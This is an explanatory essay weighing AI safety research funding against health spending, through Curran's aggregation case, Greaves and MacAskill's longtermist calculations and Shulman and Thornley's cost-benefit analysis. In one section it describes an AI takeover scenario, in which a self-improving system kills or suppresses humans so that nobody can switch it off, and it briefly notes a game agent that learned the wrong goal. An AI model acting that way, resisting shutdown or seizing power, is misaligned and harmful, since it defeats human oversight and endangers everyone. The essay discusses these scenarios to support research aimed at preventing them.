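# Longtermism and AI safety research funding as a way to reduce a whole population's risk of death

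## The choice between treating ten patients and lowering a risk for millions

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing catastrophic harm through accident, misuse or the systems' own aims. Many of its supporters are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Others defend the spending as an ordinary way to save lives, since a large enough AI disaster would kill people alive today. On both views, a donation to the research very slightly lowers the probability of death for each person in an entire population. The same money spent on health care would usually help far fewer people but do much more for each of them. Philosophers, economists and funders disagree about how to weigh these benefits against each other.

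In *Longtermism and aggregation*, the philosopher Emma Curran (2025) reduces the disagreement to one choice, which she calls Catastrophic Risk. A philanthropist named Arthur has enough money for one of two things. He can pay for a procedure that will almost certainly save ten patients who will certainly die without it. Or he can fund AI safety research (Curran writes "AI security research"). A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI-related catastrophe will kill them within their lifetimes, and Arthur's advisers tell him that his donation would cut this risk to five in ten million.

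### Fifty expected deaths against ten

The number of expected deaths is the number of people at risk multiplied by each person's probability of dying:

- Without the research: 100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths.
- With the research: 100,000,000 × 5/10,000,000 = 50 expected deaths.

The research averts 50 expected deaths, compared with almost exactly ten for the treatment. Even if Arthur's advisers had overstated the effect of the research fivefold, the two options would tie.

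But an expected number is a probability-weighted average, and here it is a poor guide to what will happen. Either the catastrophe kills all 100 million citizens or it doesn't happen and kills no one, so neither 100 deaths nor 50 is a possible outcome. A risk that strikes nearly everyone or no one is a correlated risk. If Arthur pays for the treatment, the chance that the country escapes is 99.9999%. If he funds the research, it is 99.99995%, so there is one chance in two million that his donation to research prevents the catastrophe.

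In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley make such probabilities easier to picture by imagining an enormous set of worlds like ours, in which each uncertain feature turns up as often as the evidence warrants. In two million such worlds, each with its own Arthur, 20 million patients live if every Arthur pays for the treatment, and the catastrophe strikes in two worlds on average. If every Arthur funds the research instead, the catastrophe strikes in one world on average, which saves 100 million people. But the 20 million patients die, and the research saves no one in the other worlds.

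Curran also describes a variant in which each citizen faces the same one-in-a-million risk independently of the others, as people roughly do with many accidents and illnesses. The average number of deaths stays the same, but the probabilities of different death tolls change greatly.

| Option | Expected deaths averted | Chance that it saves anyone | Number saved if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the ten patients | about 10 | nearly 1 | about 10 |
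| Fund research, correlated risk | 50 | 1 in 2 million | 100 million |
| Fund research, independent risks | 50 | nearly 1 | about 50, give or take 7 |

The standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes typically stray from the average, shows how large the change is. If *N* is the population and *p* is each person's risk, the standard deviation of the death toll is √(*Np*(1 − *p*)) when the risks are independent, or about 10 deaths around an average of 100. When the risks are fully correlated, it is *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 100,000 deaths around the same average. Curran thinks the two versions differ morally, although someone who cares only about expected deaths will treat them alike.

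### What the case includes and leaves out

The 100 million citizens in Catastrophic Risk are all alive now and face the danger within their own lifetimes. Although Curran's target is longtermism, she uses this case as a stand-in for attempts to help people in the far future, because she thinks both give a vast number of people a tiny improvement in their prospects. The case isolates the question of whether small risks add up. Even a reader who gives no weight to future generations has to choose between 50 expected deaths and ten. Longtermism also counts the people who would live later if humanity avoids disaster, and they could far outnumber everyone alive today.

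That addition matters most for disasters larger than the one Arthur faces. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They follow the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for instance through extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. A nuclear war could be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors' descendants eventually recovered, even after many thousands of years. The disaster in Curran's case is neither, because it kills 100 million people in one country and the rest of the world carries on.

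Curran concedes that her numbers are "obviously contrived". The starting risk of one in a million is very low by the standards of people who worry about AI. Ord puts the existential risk from human-level AI at 10% over the next century, which is 100,000 times as high, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different events and periods. The donation's effect, however, is large in relative terms, since a sum that would pay for ten medical procedures halves a danger to a whole nation. Arthur also knows the probabilities because his advisers supply them, but real donors don't. Shulman and Thornley point out that no global catastrophe, as they define it, has ever happened, so forecasters can't estimate its probability from historical frequency. They rely instead on near misses, statistical models and trends in technology.

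### Cost per expected death averted

Arthur's two options cost the same, so he can compare them by their results alone. Most real comparisons involve different sums of money, and they need a ratio:

**cost per expected death averted = money spent / (people at risk × reduction in each person's probability of death)**

Curran does not say how much money Arthur has. If it is $1 million, the research costs $1,000,000 / (100,000,000 × 5/10,000,000) = $20,000 per expected death averted, and the treatment costs $1,000,000 / (10 × 1) = $100,000.

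The formula uses the absolute reduction in risk, which is easy to confuse with the relative reduction. In Curran's case, the research halves each citizen's probability of death, from 0.0001% to 0.00005%. This is a relative reduction of 50% but an absolute reduction of 0.00005 percentage points, which averts 50 expected deaths. A donor needs to know the starting level to judge how much halving a risk achieves. Halving a 10% risk in the same country would avert 5 million expected deaths. Lowering that 10% risk by 0.00005 percentage points would avert the same 50 expected deaths as in Curran's case, although the relative reduction would be only one part in 200,000.

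A second mistake is to use the fall in the probability of the *catastrophe* in the formula instead of the fall in each person's probability of *death*. The two are equal for Arthur because his catastrophe kills everyone at risk, but they differ when some people would survive. Shulman and Thornley assume that a global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people, so they multiply the fall in its probability by 5/9. A fall of 0.1 percentage points then lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.

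### Statistical lives and identified ones

The ten patients are identified people, so Arthur knows whom he would be saving. The 50 deaths in the other option are statistical. They come from adding up small changes in risk, and no list of the 50 exists. Governments often reason about statistical lives. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2021) notes in its guidelines for economic analysis that many environmental rules cannot assure any individual of escaping an early death. They slightly lower the probability of one for many people, and analysts add up those small changes across the population.

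To compare such benefits with costs, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is what a population is willing to pay for small risk reductions that together avert one expected death. In an example from EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* page, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together those reductions would avert one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is the group's total of $10 million. Economists estimate willingness to pay by asking people directly or by inferring it from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs or the price households pay for smoke detectors. The current US figure in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of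 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

The agencies do not apply the measure everywhere. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone, according to Mother Jones' *In the eyes of Trump's EPA, human health is now literally worthless* (2026). The agency said it did so because its earlier estimates gave "a false sense of precision", and its administrator said it still considers lives saved when setting pollution limits.

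The EPA has also proposed a smaller unit, the micro-risk, which is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In Arthur's case, each citizen faces one micro-risk, and the research removes half of it. At $14.2 million per statistical life, a micro-risk is worth $14.20, so each citizen would pay $7.10 for the research and the country would pay $710 million. The figure may not apply well here, though. Surveys and wage studies often deal with risks of around 1 in 10,000, which is 200 times the reduction in Arthur's case, and the extra pay a worker takes for a dangerous job doesn't show what she would pay to avoid a disaster that also kills everyone she knows.

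The value of a statistical life also doesn't put a price on Arthur's other option, treating the ten patients. Each of them faces certain death, and the EPA says explicitly that the measure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

### Counting years as well as deaths

Health services that choose between treatments usually count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. The *Glossary* of NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, defines one QALY as a year of life in perfect health. Analysts estimate how many years a patient has left after a treatment and weight each year by a quality score between 0 and 1. Two years at half of full health therefore make one QALY, according to a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. A treatment that gives someone 20 extra years at a score of 0.8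 produces 16 QALYs.

NICE compares a new medicine's extra cost with the QALYs it adds. Since April 2026 its standard threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. Without discounting future benefits, the treatment worth 16 QALYs could cost up to £400,000 more than existing care at the lower end of that range, or £560,000 more at the upper end.

With Curran's numbers, the research would still rank above the treatment for Arthur if he counted QALYs instead of deaths averted. Curran gives no ages, so this assumes that the average citizen would lose 40 healthy years in the catastrophe. The research then saves 50 × 40 = 2,000 QALYs in expectation, and each of the ten patients would have to gain 200 healthy years for the treatment to match it. If the two options were closer, the choice of unit could change the ranking, because saving a child and saving a ninety-year-old each count as one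 death averted but differ greatly in QALYs.

### What the research consists of

Shulman and Thornley recommend that the US government fund two kinds of technical research, alignment and interpretability, along with work on AI governance. Alignment researchers try to ensure that even very powerful AI systems do what people intend. This is difficult, as one of their examples shows. Researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage, but when they moved the coin, they found that the model had learned to go right rather than seek the coin. Interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks, the trained systems behind modern AI, produce their behaviour, so that developers can supervise training better. People working on governance devise norms, policies and institutions, partly because companies and countries racing to build powerful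 systems may cut corners on safety.

A donation to AI safety research lowers the risk of death only if it pays for work that would not otherwise have happened, the work produces something useful, developers or governments adopt it, and it stops a disaster that nothing else would have stopped. Arthur's advisers combine these steps into one figure, five in ten million, but for an actual grant every step is open to dispute.

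### Four positions

Longtermists favour AI safety research chiefly because averting an existential catastrophe would protect all the generations that might follow, as well as people alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue that protecting people alive now is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. Advocates of spending on health now would put the money where there is good evidence that it saves lives. On anti-aggregative views, many people's weak claims to help cannot add up to outweigh one person's much stronger claim, and Curran argues that these views require Arthur to treat the ten patients.

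## The longtermist case for funding AI safety research

Longtermists worry more about disasters from which humanity would never recover than about disasters like the one in Curran's case. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he thought most people would think the opposite.

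If only the people alive at the start of the war count, most people are right that the difference between peace and the smaller war is greater than the difference between the two wars. In a world of 8 billion, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion people, and the larger war also kills the remaining 80 million. But 80 million survivors could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for a very long time. If 100 trillion more people would eventually have lived, the larger war means over 100 trillion more lives lost than the smaller one, which is more than 12,000 times the difference between the smaller war and peace.

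In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. Leaving out space settlement and conscious software, he estimated that an existential catastrophe would cause the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives. A billion people per century would reach that total in a billion years. Lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then be worth at least 10¹⁶ / 10⁸ = 100 million lives. Thorstad quotes this passage at the start of his criticism in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, because he thinks such estimates inflate the benefit.

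Greaves and MacAskill (2021) developed the idea into a comparison with health spending in *The case for strong longtermism*. They define the far future as everything after some distant date, say 100 years from now. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and produces most of its benefit there. The decisions they mean are how to spend money when any cause is eligible, and which career to choose.

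Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets against malaria as their near-term comparison. Figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell imply that nets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill accept that a more speculative project might do better, but think that even a much higher figure would barely affect their argument. They need a long-term option with an expected benefit many times larger than that of the best near-term option, a condition they call the benefit ratio. They defend it with two premises: the expected number of future people is vast, and people today can affect how the far future goes. The figures below are from the 2021 working paper. The argument also appears as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

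### How many people might live in the future

For their cautious estimate, Greaves and MacAskill assume that humans never leave the Earth and last about as long as a typical mammal species. The average for mammal species is between half a million and 6 million years, and they use a modest figure of a million years, or 10,000 centuries. At 10 billion lives per century, that gives 10,000 × 10 billion = 10¹⁴ future lives, or 100 trillion. The population figure is also modest, since the United Nations expects the world population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

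Thornley, in his *Summary* of the paper, reaches the same total with a different calculation. The Earth will probably stay habitable for about a billion years, which is 10 million centuries. If humanity lasted that long, at 10 billion lives per century, 10¹⁷ more people would live. Even a 0.1% chance of lasting that long adds 10¹⁴ lives to the expected number.

That route works because a few possible futures with enormous populations can account for most of the expected number of future people, even if those futures are unlikely. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out almost at once, her expected number falls only by half. If she gives a 1% chance to a future with a trillion people per century for 100 million years, her expected number rises to about 100 times the cautious estimate.

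Greaves and MacAskill take their larger scenarios from work by Toby Newberry, who estimated how long civilisation might last in different places and how many people it could support there:

| Scenario | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Humanity settles the Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Humanity settles the Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

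Digital minds would be conscious AI systems, which Greaves and MacAskill count as people if their moral status is at least comparable to that of humans. They offer their main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives as a minimum for any reasonable estimate, not as a weighted sum over this table. A 0.1% chance of settling the Solar System without digital minds is enough to reach that minimum, as is a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the Milky Way.

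Nobody has a track record of forecasting such things, and Greaves and MacAskill don't want their argument to depend entirely on tiny chances of speculative futures. They therefore repeat each calculation with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a cautious one of 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. The cautious figure matters most because a reader can accept it without assuming that either will happen.

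### Whether anyone can affect the far future

A large future matters to a donor only if her money can change it. Most effects of an action fade or become impossible to predict, so after a few centuries the expected difference between two choices may be close to zero. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and agree that it holds for some decisions.

They argue that it fails when the world could soon settle into one of several conditions that tend to last, which they call persistent states. Extinction is the clearest example, because humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival also tends to last, if humanity can expect to exist for many thousands of years once it gets through its present dangers. An action that slightly raises the chance of survival over the coming decades therefore changes the expected value of every later century, and nobody has to foresee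 what people will do in those centuries.

Asteroid detection is one such action. By 2012 a NASA survey had tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, at a cost of $71 million. Finding the remaining asteroids wider than 10 kilometres would cost up to $1.2 billion. The chance that one of them hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that a collision would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that risk by 5%. Multiplying the three figures gives a reduction in extinction risk of about 1 in 300 billion.

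Greaves and MacAskill argue that a donor who doubts that any such project is worthwhile can instead pay for research into which projects would work, or invest the money until a good one appears. They conclude that the washing-out objection succeeds only if no worthwhile project exists now and it is nearly certain that nobody will find one later. Even Thorstad, in a talk on *The scope of longtermism*, accepts that the view probably holds for a philanthropist today who is willing to fund any cause, but doubts that it holds for many other decisions.

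### What $100 of AI safety spending achieves

Greaves and MacAskill's calculation for AI has two inputs of its own, the size of the risk and the share of it that money can remove. The budget covers policy work as well as technical research. On the cautious population estimate, the steps are:

- The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.
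- Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, or 1 in 100.
- So $1 billion lowers the risk by 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000, which is 0.001 percentage points.
- There are 10 million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so $100 lowers the risk by 1 in a trillion.
- With 10¹⁴ expected future lives, $100 is worth 10¹⁴ / 10¹² = 100 lives.

Bednets save 0.025 lives for the same money, so AI safety spending does 4,000 times as much good on the estimate least favourable to it. Greaves and MacAskill's results for other risks are much weaker:

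| Lives saved, or equivalent value, per $100 | With 10¹⁴ future lives | With 10¹⁸ | With 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Malaria nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the cautious estimate, AI is the only one of the three risks where more spending does more good than spending on bed nets. But its lead over pandemics comes mostly from the assumed cost of reducing the risk, which is less certain than the size of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of extinction from a pandemic at about 1 in 22,000, so the AI risk is 22 times as high. They also assume that it takes $250 billion to cut the pandemic risk by 1%, and only $1 billion to cut the AI risk by 1%. This 250-fold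 difference is partly a result of the sources they used. The $250 billion is at the very top of the range of expected costs, and it would pay for a broad strengthening of health systems that was not designed to prevent extinction.

The two AI inputs have very different support. The 0.1% risk is deliberately low. Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put it between 1% and 10%, and a survey of 352 AI researchers gave a median of 5%. Expert opinion about an unprecedented event is weak evidence, but these estimates do show that 0.1% is low by the field's standards. No survey or trial supports the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter under Thornley's summary knew of nobody working on catastrophic risk who thought $1 billion would achieve as little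 as a 1-in-100,000 reduction. That comment describes opinion within a field that people are unlikely to join if they doubt the work achieves anything.

On the cautious population estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety would match the nets if it lowered the risk by just 1 in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill give an example that falls below this threshold. If the AI risk is 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of it, then $100 would save an expected 0.001 lives, 1/25 as many as if spent on nets. They consider this combination of inputs unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious. Someone who thinks that today's safety research will have no bearing on the systems that eventually pose the danger might find it reasonable.

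With these inputs, AI safety research comes out ahead of the nets only if future generations are counted. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and only those deaths are counted, reducing the risk by 1 in a trillion per $100 would avert 0.008 expected deaths, about a third of what the nets achieve for the same money. A donor who leaves out future people would have to assume a higher risk or more effective research for AI safety to come out ahead.

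The argument from these ratios to strong longtermism is short. Let *N* be the largest near-term benefit available, and let the largest far-future benefit available without net near-term harm be *kN*. The best option overall is then worth at least *kN*, and any option within 10% of the best is worth at least 0.9*kN*. At most *N* of that can come from the near term, so the far-future part is at least (0.9*k* − 1)*N*. If *k* is 4,000, the far-future part is at least 3,599 times the largest near-term benefit. By the same reasoning, the option also achieves almost 90% of the largest far-future benefit available. If *k* were 2, the far-future part might be smaller than the near-term part, so Greaves and MacAskill need a large ratio.

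### Why AI stands out among the risks

An asteroid can affect the long-run future by causing extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. AI could also produce a world full of people or conscious machines in which things go badly for as long as it lasts. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen, both involving artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.

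In a takeover, a human-level system designs better versions of itself until it is superintelligent. Whatever its goals, it can pursue them better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so it has a reason to kill humans or suppress them permanently. In an entrenchment, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers prevent rebellions and coups, and before its leader dies he hands control to a system that shares his goals. That system could copy itself indefinitely and would never age, so it might stay in power for as long as civilisation lasted.

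These outcomes matter even to people who see nothing bad in extinction beyond the deaths it involves. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of additional people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction does not make people worse off by preventing them from ever existing, so someone who holds this view may see little long-term value in preventing it. But if a large population will exist either way, it matters on both views whether those people live well. A pessimist who expects the future to be bad on balance also has strong reason to improve it, even though she has no reason to prolong it.

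A person-affecting donor can't use the figure of 100 lives per $100 without adjusting it, though, because some of the catastrophes it covers would leave nobody alive. Greaves and MacAskill don't say what share would instead leave a large population living under a terrible regime. If only a tenth would, and each of those was as bad as extinction is on the total view, the figure would fall to 10 lives per $100, which is still 400 times the figure for nets.

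MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, go further and argue that longtermists should not judge actions only by their effect on existential risk. Their target is a rule of thumb from Bostrom called Maxipok, on which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a catastrophe. A misaligned AI might keep humans alive, much as humans conserve giant pandas, in a future that is otherwise worth almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of an action into two parts:

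**gain in expected value = (*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b* + *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*)**

*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. *x* marks the action, and *b* marks a baseline in which the money or time goes to waste. In one example, governments can end a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but its lasting authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 100 at the baseline, ending the risk adds 1 and the authoritarian control subtracts 5, for a net loss of 4. Under maxipok, governments should still form the world government because doing so raises *P*.

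Greaves and MacAskill's calculation may therefore leave out something relevant to a donor interested in AI, since it counts only the catastrophes that the money prevents. MacAskill and Assadi expect that artificial general intelligence could set the distribution of power for a very long time. Work on keeping power widely spread could then be valuable even if it did not change the probability of catastrophe.

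AI safety research also stood out in 2021 because few funders supported it. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a focus on it, and spent less than $30 million a year on it. They call this neglect crucial to their argument, because the best opportunities usually go first and each further dollar tends to achieve less. They aren't sure strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney similarly distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive kind, and they leave open which is more plausible. So the case supports funding the research when it is as neglected as Greaves and MacAskill describe, but it doesn't establish how much money would be enough.

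### From doing the most good to what people ought to do

All this concerns which option does the most good, and many philosophers deny that people must always choose that option. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add an argument from the size of the stakes:

1. People ought to choose an option close to the best when far more good is at stake than usual, the personal cost is comparatively small, and no serious moral constraint stands in the way.
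2. The most important decisions today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option close to the best.

If strong longtermism is right about value, the near-best options are those that do the most for the far future. Premise 1 is weaker than a general duty to do the most good, since it still allows parents to save their own child first and allows that torture may be wrong whatever the benefit. It rules out only a morality in which the stakes never matter, such as Kant's notorious view that one must not lie even to save a friend's life. Many people think the stakes do matter in wartime, when citizens can lose their usual freedom to buy luxuries or avoid danger.

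Premise 2 is easiest to accept when applied to a donor with a fixed charitable budget. Someone who has already decided to give away $1 million loses nothing more by choosing AI safety over bednets, and she violates nobody's rights. How much a person or a society should give in total is less clear, because the sacrifice could become very large. Greaves and MacAskill reply that if there is a limit to what morality can demand, hardly anyone in a rich country is near it. They also deny that their view would justify atrocities for the sake of the future, because constraints against atrocities may be close to absolute and some other action would almost always do about as much long-term good.

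The objection most relevant to Arthur's choice is that tiny benefits to individuals don't create a duty, however many people receive them. Greaves and MacAskill answer with cases where each beneficiary gains very little but a duty seems clear, such as a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or someone deciding whether to join an important protest. But they accept in a footnote that nobody in these examples gives up the chance to save many identified people. Arthur would give up that chance by funding the research, so the examples don't settle his case.

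Other critics argue that duties to future people are weak because present choices determine who will be born. A different AI policy would lead different couples to meet and different children to exist, so few people in the far future could say that the policy made them worse off. Greaves and MacAskill point out that this is equally true of climate policy, and they think governments clearly must act to limit the damage from climate change, most of which will fall on people not yet born.

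### What the case depends on

Some assumptions matter less than they appear to. Greaves and MacAskill use expected value and the total view to keep the sums simple, but a donor who dislikes risk has, if anything, more reason to prevent catastrophes, and the AI case can survive without the total view if bad lasting regimes are likely enough. The argument is much more exposed on these points:

- A life counts equally whenever it is lived. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that the importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. Suppose instead that a life counts for 1% less with each year of delay, and that the 10¹⁴ future lives are spread evenly over a million years. The whole future then counts for about 10 billion present lives, and $100 of AI safety spending is worth 0.01 lives, less than half the figure for nets. Almost all moral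 philosophers reject this kind of discounting. In a survey of economists who specialise in the subject, 38% agreed with them.
- The benefit lasts. If humanity escapes an AI catastrophe this century and dies out in the next, most of the 10¹⁴ lives disappear from the sum.
- The spending lowers the risk on balance. Research can backfire, for instance by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to treat success as no more likely than harm.
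- Small donations achieve their share of what large ones do. On the AI figures, $10,000 lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion. Greaves and MacAskill expect small donors to do at least as well per dollar, because organisations in the field accept donations of any size and extra money usually achieves less as budgets grow.
- Tiny probabilities deserve their full weight. A society that spends $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe is accepting odds better than those that lead people to wear a cycle helmet. A donor with $10,000 faces odds that almost no everyday decision resembles, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that the objection has more force against her.

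Greaves and MacAskill think the weakest points in their argument are the cost-effectiveness figures, the difficulty of knowing the long-run effects of any action, and the reliance on very small probabilities.

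## The case from the lives of people alive today

Someone who doubts that humanity will last a million years, or who gives no weight to people not yet born, can still ask whether people alive now should pay for AI safety research to protect themselves. With Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low inputs, the research averts only about a third as many present deaths per dollar as malaria nets do. Shulman and Thornley start from higher estimates of the danger and ask instead whether the spending passes cost-benefit analysis, the test US agencies apply to road safety and pollution rules. A project passes if the people it protects would pay more to reduce their own risk than the project costs.

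This test is much easier to pass than a comparison with malaria nets, which save a life for around $4,000. A project that costs $2 million per expected death averted is cheap by the standards of American safety regulation, but a donor could save about 500 times as many lives by spending the same money on nets for Africa.

### From a 17% risk to 181,500 lives

Shulman and Thornley consider three dangers over the next 100 years and take most of their figures from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord's 10% for the existential risk from AI is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe. He puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 3% and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Shulman and Thornley assume that such a war would kill at least 5 billion people. They then work down to the risk for one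 American over one decade:

- If the three dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The chance of a global catastrophe is therefore about 17% per century.
- If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade, because 0.9815¹⁰ is about 0.83.
- Allowing for survivors, each person's risk of dying in a global catastrophe is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%.
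- About 6% of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which brings the average down to about 1%. That is roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimate the most speculative of the three, since nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already existed when they wrote and human-level AI did not. They cite similar forecasts, including a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. They also note that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were reworded slightly. All these AI estimates date from 2022 or earlier, so they predate any systems built since. The assumption of a constant risk per decade is also doubtful, because the risk from AI could be concentrated in earlier or later decades.

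The next step is a package of measures that the US government could fund for ten years:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other pandemic defences | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors wastewater and waterways for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| More staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
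| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the cost up to $400 billion and assume that the package lowers the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. This would lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points and prevent at least 181,500 expected deaths in a population of 330 million.

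At $7 million per statistical life, the bottom of the government's range when Shulman and Thornley wrote, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The standard rules require analysts to discount later benefits, trying rates of both 3% and 7% a year, according to *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a guidance document from the White House budget office (OMB). Shulman and Thornley use 7% and assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. This reduces the benefit to $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion, still well above the $400 billion cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the benefits exceed the cost even if only those Americans are counted.

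Most of these choices make the package look worse than it might be. At the US Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million per life, the discounted benefit would be $1.31 trillion. The calculation also leaves out foreigners' lives and smaller disasters that the package might prevent. But the result depends on valuing lives the way transport regulators do. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, which is closer to what health analysts use, the benefit to people alive today is only $412 billion, less than the package's full cost.

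The weakest input is the fall of 0.1 percentage points, because no study has measured the package's effect on the risk. Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend the figure fully. It requires the package to prevent a catastrophe this decade in one out of 1,000 of their imagined worlds. They consider this a low bar and think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. Measured against a starting risk of 1.85%, a fall of 0.1 points removes about one eighteenth of the danger, which seems a modest effect for $400 billion. The margin is still thinner than the headline figures suggest, since on the conservative valuation the package is worth less to living Americans than it costs if the true fall is below 0.077 points.

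### How much of the package is about AI

AI safety and governance make up about 3% of the itemised cost, and pandemic defences about 94%. A package can be worth funding as a whole even if one small part of it is useless, so the overall result isn't enough to conclude that the AI research is.

Shulman and Thornley can also argue for the pandemic measures without forecasting anything unprecedented, which nobody can do for research to prevent an AI disaster that kills billions. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have come about once a century. Economists have put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

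On the conservative valuation, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the risk is worth $517 billion to living Americans, so the $10 billion for AI would break even by itself if it lowered the risk by 0.0019 points, or about 1 in 52,000. Ord's 10% risk, spread evenly over the century, comes to about 1% per decade, and the research would have to remove less than one five-hundredth of that. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of AI spending lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. At that rate, $10 billion would achieve about five times the reduction needed to break even, if the whole benefit came within the decade. So AI safety research is easily worth its cost on the assumptions common among people who work on it. A government that expected current research to achieve nothing would reach the opposite conclusion, whatever figures it used in the rest of the calculation.

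Alexandrie and Eden, economists outside the longtermist camp, agree in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* that many measures against global catastrophes are likely to pass standard cost-benefit analysis. They cite Shulman and Thornley in support, so this is agreement more than independent evidence.

Shulman and Thornley argue that the spending would be a good deal for the people who pay for it, and they blame a collective action problem for governments' failure to do it already. A safer world is in almost everyone's interest, but a person who campaigns for one bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Countries face a similar problem. On the conservative figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries that split the bill would all gain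 from it.

### Why a democracy could not act on the longtermist argument

Shulman and Thornley think this case is the right basis for government policy even if longtermism is true, because the best-known longtermist argument would justify asking too much of people alive today. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then a minuscule reduction in existential risk justifies almost any sacrifice by the present generation. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of the future population, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million would be worth a million lives.

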